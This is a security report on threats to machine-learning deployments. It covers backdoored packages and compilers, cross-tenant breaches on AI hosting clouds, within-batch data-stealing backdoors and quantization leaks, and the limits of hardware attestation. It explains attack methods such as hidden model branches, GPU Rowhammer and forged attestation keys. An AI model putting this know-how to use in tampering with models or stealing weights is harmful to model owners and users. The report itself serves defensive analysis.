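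| Incident | What the intruder needed | What users could have seen | What would have protected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | A package name that was free on PyPI | An extra program in the package and strange network traffic | A lock file with the hash of the real package |
| PyTorch test machines, 2023 | One accepted contribution | Nothing, because the researchers reported the flaw instead of publishing a release | For a malicious release, an independent rebuild from source |
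| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Keys exposed by the malicious Trivy | Crashes, and a release without matching source | A lock file, or a few days' delay before updating |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A master key that LiteLLM hadn't revoked | A properly signed official release, until the malware ran | A lock file, or a few days' delay before updating |

PyPI recommends the delay in the last column and gives three days as an example. A three-day delay would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks, but from the torchtriton attack only for the first three of its five days. The delay works because somebody else installs the new version first and notices the malware. A compiler that added a hidden branch to models could easily go undetected for three days, because early users would see nothing wrong.

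### The compiler backdoors "in the wild"

The July 2025 survey by Childress and colleagues treats Protect AI's scanner findings as confirmed cases. It says the models acquired hidden branches when they were exported to the ONNX format or saved in TensorFlow's, and cites two "disclosures", PAIT-ONNX-200 and PAIT-TF-200, as evidence.

These are the codes of two scanner warnings, one for ONNX and one for TensorFlow. Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats* page on the ONNX warning explains what it means when a model "reportedly has this issue". Palo Alto Networks now publishes the same explanation under the same title, and the only victim it describes is an imaginary bank whose model misreads cheques. Protect AI's page on the TensorFlow warning is equally general. None of these pages names an infected model or a tampered export tool, or gives the date of an incident.

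The survey also quotes Protect AI as having "identified additional architectural backdoors". In Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), that phrase introduces a sentence about extending the scanner from ONNX to other formats such as TensorFlow. The post doesn't give the number of backdoors, and its overall count of warnings includes files that can run arbitrary code, whatever their author intended. Protect AI also says it is working to reduce false positives.

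Some models carry the ONNX warning. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* marks an NVIDIA model "Suspicious" after a scan in July 2026, and Palo Alto Networks' *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* gives the same result for a small game-playing model. Protect AI's *uwg / upscaler* labels a model "Safe" overall but "Suspicious" under this rule.

The last result suggests how a false alarm might arise. Protect AI describes an architectural backdoor as typically a parallel path from a model's input to its output. Many programs that enlarge pictures have a harmless path of this kind, because they stretch the original picture directly and use the network only to add detail. A game-playing model may likewise have an input listing the legal moves, which goes almost straight to the output to rule out illegal ones. Finding out whether this explains any of the three warnings would require looking at the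 models' graphs.

The disclosures therefore establish a detection category, and the scans flagged some model files, but neither shows that anyone tampered with a toolchain. Even a proven backdoor in one of these files wouldn't show that a compiler or exporter had inserted it, since the model's designer could have added it or somebody could have edited the file later. To blame the exporter, an investigator would need the model as it was before export and either a copy of the tampered tool or a clean export without the backdoor.

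The survey also uses the term "real-world incident" loosely. Alongside torchtriton, it lists structural backdoors in TrojAI, a US government benchmark whose organisers plant the backdoors so that researchers can practise finding them.

### Do intruders want anything besides credentials?

The record may suggest that model backdoors are a remote worry because intruders prefer credentials. The incentives support this reading, since a stolen cloud key works immediately and the thief doesn't need to know anything about the victim's models. Stolen credentials can also lead to the next victim. PyPI describes malware on one developer's machine finding the keys to another package, which the intruder then uses to spread more malware.

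An intruder would earn nothing from a backdoored compiler until someone used it to compile a valuable model that the intruder could send a trigger to. The October intruder had full control of LiteLLM's repositories for 11 days and, according to Jensen and Wang, searched mainly for keys to paid AI services.

The opposite reading is that the same access would be enough to plant a backdoor, and that a successful one would rarely be discovered. The torchtriton and PyTorch test-machine cases are good evidence that the access would be enough. LiteLLM is weaker evidence because it contains no model compiler. But prompts and answers pass through it, so an intruder could have changed a model's answers there without anything like ImpNet.

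The malware in these cases was conspicuous because it copied files and contacted outside servers, and in March it also crashed machines. Trend Micro argues that without the crashes the theft would have continued unnoticed. That is probably too strong, since LiteLLM noticed the October release within 80 minutes, and PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan its packages for malware. These scans would be much less likely to catch a model backdoor.

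Even so, anyone can download a public release that contains a backdoored compiler and compare it with its source. Investigators are likely to do so after a known break-in, as LiteLLM did in March. The backdoor would be least likely to be found if the break-in also went unnoticed. GitHub did not notice Khan for five days, and LiteLLM apparently did not notice the October intruder until the malicious release came out. An intruder who never published anything conspicuous might have stayed longer.

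The two readings also conflict less than they seem to, because stealing credentials can be the first stage of tampering with a model. Someone who has a company's cloud keys may be able to replace a compiled artefact in its storage, or edit the model itself, without compromising the compiler. The change would affect only that company, which might suit an intruder who wanted to alter one fraud-detection system and avoid attention elsewhere.

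Publicly known intruders may also be unrepresentative. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes the group behind the March attack as one that taunts its victims and tries to cause as much damage as possible. A spy agency would behave differently. Khan mentions SolarWinds, a software company whose build system intruders used to insert spying code into its updates. Those intruders, whose attack became public in 2020, stayed hidden for months and went on to spy on only selected customers. They are a better guide to who would want a model backdoor than a group that steals keys in bulk, though no similar attack on a machine-learning compiler is publicly known.

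### What the absence of known cases can show

There appears to be no public case of an intruder altering a compiler to plant a backdoor in someone's model. How much this absence proves depends on how likely it is that such a backdoor would have been discovered.

Suppose that intruders had planted n backdoors and that each had an independent probability d of becoming publicly known. The chance of hearing about none of them would be

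(1 − d)^n

Nobody knows d, the chance that a given backdoor becomes known, but 5% is a reasonable guess for a well-hidden one. If ten were in use, there would be a 60% chance that none had become known. If 100 were in use, the chance would be below 1%. The absence of known cases is therefore decent evidence against widespread use but only weak evidence against a handful of targeted attacks. Someone who initially thought ten backdoors and none equally likely should now put the chance of ten at about 37%.

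For crude backdoors, d would be much higher, so the absence of known cases is better evidence against them. This absence is also consistent with ordinary criminals having easier ways to make money. It can't show that the attack is difficult, because the PyTorch researchers obtained the necessary access in 2023 and didn't use it.

The lack of reported backdoors would be stronger evidence of their absence if more people checked for them. Few model owners rebuild their compilers from source, and few compare a sample of the deployed model's answers with those of the uncompiled model. If enough owners ran these checks to raise d, the chance of detecting a given backdoor, to 50%, the chance that ten backdoors would all stay hidden would drop from 60% to about 0.1%.

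## Shared AI clouds: failures of isolation and what hardware attestation proves

If a company runs its models on a shared cloud, an intruder can run code close to them by opening an account there, without breaking into the company. Providers have to let customers run code because many model formats include it, and hosting such a model means running that code. Providers often separate customers with containers, which bundle a program with its libraries and restrict which parts of the machine it can access. The containers on one machine share its operating system, so a single flaw in that system can expose every customer on the machine.

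### What one tenant could reach

In 2024, Wiz described getting into Hugging Face's hosting service by uploading a model in pickle, a Python format that can run code as soon as a program loads the file. Hugging Face scanned for dangerous pickle files and labelled them, but still ran them. The model's code obtained passwords and keys from the shared cluster, which Wiz says could have given access to other customers' private models.

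The team then tried Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting apps. The machine that built their app could reach an internal registry of many customers' container images, and anyone who could reach the registry could overwrite them. An intruder could therefore have replaced an app, along with any compiled model inside it, after its owner had tested it.

Wiz's team gained even wider access to SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models. *SAPwned* describes how they started as an ordinary customer, with a container that had almost no network access. SAP barred containers from running as administrator but let them run under the network filter's own user ID, which was exempt from the filter's rules. The team used that ID to bypass the filter and found internal servers that required no password. They could read and modify SAP's container images and build artefacts, open folders of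 code and training data sorted by customer, and take over the whole cluster. Control of the cluster also let them read customers' keys to outside cloud accounts. Wiz reported the flaws in January 2024. SAP released a fix in February, Wiz got around it 12 days later, and SAP finished the repairs in May.

On Replicate, another hosting service, the weak point was a central queue of customers' requests. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that the team's container shared a network connection with a neighbouring container that had already logged in to the queue. The team injected commands into that connection to divert a request, read the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could change the answer. They tried this only on a second account of their own. Inspecting the compiled model would not have revealed the change, because it happened after the answer had left the model.

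Replicate fixed that flaw, but the team later reached the same queue through another one, in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which many GPU clouds use to give containers access to the graphics card. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how this flaw let a malicious container read the host's files. On Replicate, those files included the queue's password. On DigitalOcean, they included credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which exposed models, source code and customers' secrets.

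NVIDIA fixed the toolkit, and in May 2025 Wiz reported another flaw in it. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a privileged program on the host prepares the graphics card whenever a container starts. This program inherited settings from the customer's container, and one of them could make it load a library that the customer had supplied. A three-line file was enough to take control of the host and every other tenant's models on that machine. NVIDIA published its security notice in July. Wiz advises providers to put a stronger barrier than a container, such as a virtual machine, around each tenant.

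A flaw in Google's Vertex AI, fixed in April 2026, let an outsider replace a model between its upload and its deployment. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, explains that Google's Python library chose a predictable storage location if the customer didn't name one. The library didn't check who owned that location, so an attacker could create it in advance. In Unit 42's test, the attacker's program replaced the uploaded model after 1.4 seconds, and Google's service fetched the replacement a second later.

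Unit 42's replacement stole credentials that gave access to trained weights from other deployments in the same Google-managed project. The researchers were working in their own test environment, so this doesn't show that they could have read another company's weights. An attacker could also have substituted a backdoored model, though a hash check before loading would have detected the swap. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in February Google had patched a similar flaw that also let attackers run code across tenants.

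Checking the file doesn't help if another user of the same GPU can alter the model's code after it has loaded. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *GPUBreach* on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 using Rowhammer, which accesses rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in adjacent rows. They flipped bits in the tables that control which memory each program can use, which gave them access to everything on the card. They could copy a language model's weights, or change a single branch in the machine code of cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that handles matrix multiplication. That change cut the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to zero. The whole takeover took under 20 seconds, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

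An owner who compared a few of the running model's answers with a reference run would soon notice such crude sabotage. But an attacker who can write anywhere in the card's memory could probably make a subtler change.

Lin and colleagues assumed that the card's error correction was off, as it was by default at two cloud providers they checked. Error correction repairs one flipped bit in a block of memory and detects two, but it can mistake three flipped bits for one and change the block to a wrong value. *GPUThor* (2026) reports a takeover of an A6000 with error correction on. In The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA responds that the same technique caused no errors on cards with two other types of memory. One of these, HBM2e, belongs to a family common in data-centre GPUs, so the danger so far is mainly to workstation cards, which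 some clouds also rent out.

| Where | What the researchers could read | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Secrets in the shared cluster, customers' container images | Container images |
| SAP AI Core, 2024 | Training data, code, customers' cloud keys, build artefacts | Container images and build artefacts |
| Replicate, 2024 | Prompts and answers | Answers |
| DigitalOcean, 2025 | Models, source code, customers' secrets | Not reported |
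| Vertex AI, 2026 | The uploaded model, weights from other deployments in the project | The uploaded model |
| Shared RTX A6000, 2026 | Everything in the card's memory | Everything in the card's memory, including compiled code |

Wiz sells cloud security, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the providers accepted its findings and fixed the flaws. Wiz says no customer data was compromised at Replicate or SAP. Tenants could have tampered with compiled artefacts on several services, but the cases are not evidence that any did.

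### Several customers in one batch

Customers can also affect one another inside a single run of a model. A server often puts several customers' requests in the same batch to keep a GPU busy, but each answer should depend only on its own request.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes hidden branches that break the isolation between requests in a batch. When an attacker's prompt starts with the trigger, the branch copies data between positions in the batch, so that the attacker receives the victim's answer or the victim receives the attacker's. Another version makes the model repeat the user's prompt in its answer. At the best place in the network, this worked 93% to 100% of the time on three language models. The attacker can't choose whose request lands in the same batch, so the attack suits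 bulk eavesdropping better than spying on one person. Küchler and colleagues put the branches in model files but note that a compromised compiler could also add them.

Their defence is an information-flow check on the model's graph. The checker gives each user in the batch a number. For every value in the graph, it records the lowest and highest user number that could have influenced that value. When an operation combines two values, it combines their labels:

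(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

A value that depends only on user 1 has the label (1, 1). Multiplying it by a weight, which belongs to no user, leaves the label unchanged. Combining it with a value from user 2 gives (1, 2), and the checker reports a leak if that label reaches an output. The checker tracks labels along every path in the graph regardless of the numeric values, so nobody has to guess which input triggers the leak.

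Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face. It proved that 361 kept users apart and found leaks in 269. It reached neither result for the other 1,050, partly because it needs fixed array sizes and a rule for every operation in the graph.

Nobody had planted the 269 leaks. They came from DynamicQuantizeLinear, an ONNX operation that converts numbers to 8 bits while the model is running. It spaces 256 levels evenly between the smallest and largest numbers in the whole batch:

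step = (max − min) / 255

Suppose Ann's numbers range from −1 to 1. If she is alone in the batch, the step is about 0.0078, and a value of 0.3 becomes 0.298. If Ben joins the batch with numbers from −4 to 4, the step grows to about 0.031 and Ann's 0.3 becomes 0.314, so her output now depends on Ben's input.

Küchler and colleagues thought this leak might be difficult to exploit, but Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues exploited it in the laboratory in *Quantamination* (2026). Their attacker shares a batch with the victim and records the tiny change this causes in the attacker's own output. The attacker then tries possible tokens on a private copy of the model until one causes the same change. On three language models, the attack recovered at least 99.6% of the victim's tokens in the runs that finished within four hours. It took roughly 1,000 to 1,300 guesses per token on the two general-purpose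 models.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The largest model had only 135 million parameters, each batch held two requests, and the probabilities had to match to within a millionth. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a commercial service 20 times at temperature zero, the probabilities varied between runs, and this variation could hide the signal. But the risky setting was the default for one 8-bit mode of vLLM and for dynamic quantization in ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. Calculating a separate quantization step for each token removes the leak. Many serving programs already do this, and it can be faster.

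The information-flow check is less useful against a malicious compiler. It works only if the compiler translates the graph faithfully, and a malicious one could add the copying after the check. The check also wouldn't flag ImpNet's branch, which changes only the answer to the request that contains the trigger. Each proof covers one set of array sizes, so the owner has to repeat the check for every set they deploy.

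### How attestation works

Confidential computing is the main technical defense against failures of isolation. The processor encrypts a tenant's memory and stops the host's software from reading it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way. Such a protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE.

Encryption wouldn't help much if the provider could quietly load different software into the protected machine. The chip therefore also produces an attestation, a signed statement of what it has loaded:

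1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and certifies a signing key that depends on it.
2. As the protected machine starts, the system hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the result to a running measurement: new measurement = H(old measurement ‖ H(software)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. Changing a single byte, or the order of the pieces, changes the final value.
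3. The customer sends a new random number. The chip signs a report containing this number, the measurement, and a public encryption key created inside the protected machine. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report.
4. The customer checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the measurement with the published value for the software they expect.
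5. If everything matches, the customer encrypts their data with the public key from the report. Only the protected machine can decrypt it.

NVIDIA's H100, which shipped as a confidential GPU in 2023 according to the blog Unmitigated Risk, adds its own report. Suppose a hospital wants to run a compiled image classifier on a rented H100. It puts the classifier and its runtime in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, and the processor attests to that machine. The GPU then signs a report on its firmware and settings, and software in the virtual machine compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values. If both reports are correct, the hospital releases the key that unlocks the classifier's weights, and the processor and GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

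The GPU's report doesn't cover the classifier or the kernels that the GPU will run. The hospital has to include them in the virtual machine's measurement, or have the measured software check their hashes before loading them. Otherwise, someone could swap the compiled file without changing either report.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an Apple device, automates the comparison. Apple lists the measurements of every production release in a public log designed so that nobody can secretly remove or alter an entry. The device encrypts each request only for servers whose attestations match the log, so a server with unlisted software can't read it. Users still have to trust Apple's chips, its certificates and the software on the device.

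### What a matching measurement proves

A match proves that the machine loaded exactly the expected software, provided that the chip and its signing key are sound, but not that the software behaves as intended. If the hospital had compiled its classifier with ImpNet's altered compiler, the hidden branch would be part of the expected file, and every server would attest to it correctly. Attestation would also fail to reveal a model crafted to misbehave only after compilation, even with an unaltered compiler.

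Attestation is most useful after the model's owner has checked the compiled file in some other way. If the owner has proved it equivalent to the original model, or confirmed it with a reproducible build, attestation can show that a remote server is running that same file.

Attested hardware would also have limited the damage in several of the cloud break-ins. If each tenant had had a separate protected machine, an attacker who used the NVIDIA toolkit flaw to control the host would have found the other tenants' memory encrypted. A replaced container image would have changed the start-up measurement. Replicate's queue would have revealed little if customers had encrypted their prompts for an attested machine and received encrypted answers. But a start-up measurement can't reveal bits flipped later, and it doesn't keep users apart if the approved software mixes their data in a batch.

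Customers also learn little from a measurement if they can't see the software it covers. Apple has promised to publish the software image of every production release of Private Cloud Compute within 90 days of logging it. It also publishes source code for some security-critical parts and provides tools for running the images on a Mac.

This makes it harder for Apple to target one person with an altered release, as a dishonest compilation service could do to one customer. The phone would reject an unlisted version, and anyone could inspect a listed one. But researchers mostly have machine code to read, so they could still miss a well-hidden branch. They may also receive the image weeks after people have started sending data to servers running it.

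Google offers less for its confidential virtual machines, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. Google publishes the firmware that starts these machines and signs the firmware's measurements, so customers can confirm that they have the binary Google intended. But it doesn't publish the source code, and outsiders can't reproduce the build.

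The post also describes a gap in what customers can check. The host supplies tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain code that the virtual machine's operating system runs. Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables, so it could in principle publish clean firmware and deliver a backdoor through them. A correct firmware measurement therefore isn't enough to rule out a backdoor, though this doesn't suggest that Google has delivered one.

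Microsoft has published the source code of the layer that manages Azure's confidential machines, but customers can't confirm that the running binary was built from that code. AWS's Nitro system produces a simpler report, signed only by AWS, but doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's systems do. According to the post, customers of all three companies have to trust the operator for now.

### The physical attacks of 2025

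Attestation depends on the signing key staying secret. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted such keys from fully updated Intel and AMD servers. The Hacker News (2025) describes a device, built from parts costing under $1,000, that records the traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. The traffic is encrypted, but SC Media explains that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker can work out a key by watching for repeated values while the processor uses it.

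An attacker with the key can sign a report for software that isn't running. According to the *Physical integrity* post, the researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at the highest trust level. The keys also let them bypass NVIDIA's protection and run AI workloads outside any TEE. In the hospital's case, a dishonest operator could pretend to have a protected machine, receive the key to the weights, and copy or alter the classifier.

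A month earlier, an attack called WireTap had extracted signing keys from SGX, an older Intel system, on servers with DDR4 memory. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and neither planned a fix. The weakness is in the memory-encryption hardware, so a software update can't repair it, and affected servers will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

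Despite these attacks, confidential computing still protects customers from other tenants, who can't attach a device to the server over the internet. An outsider would also find it hard to get past the guards and locks of a large data centre. But the operator already has physical access to the servers, and one attraction of confidential computing was that customers wouldn't have to trust the operator.

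An ordinary Intel report shows that the processor is genuine but not who has it, so somebody could also extract a key from a server in their basement and use it to impersonate a machine in a guarded data centre. The post says this is a particular problem on Google Cloud, where nothing in the report ties the processor to Google's premises. Azure's and AWS's reports do identify the operator.

Intel has proposed a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. A customer could then reject any processor that Google, for example, hadn't endorsed. When the post appeared in 2026, the scheme was optional and Intel hadn't released the tools for it. Google was reportedly working on its own way to link processors to its data centres. Either method would stop an outsider from passing off their own processor as the operator's,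 but wouldn't stop a dishonest operator or a corrupt employee.

An owner who can't fully trust any one operator could run the same model with two and compare the answers. This makes secret tampering harder but theft easier. If each operator independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are dishonest is 0.25%, but the chance that at least one is dishonest and could steal the weights rises from 5% to 9.75%. The owner should also compile the two copies with different tools, because if both operators ran the same backdoored file, they would return the same wrong answer.
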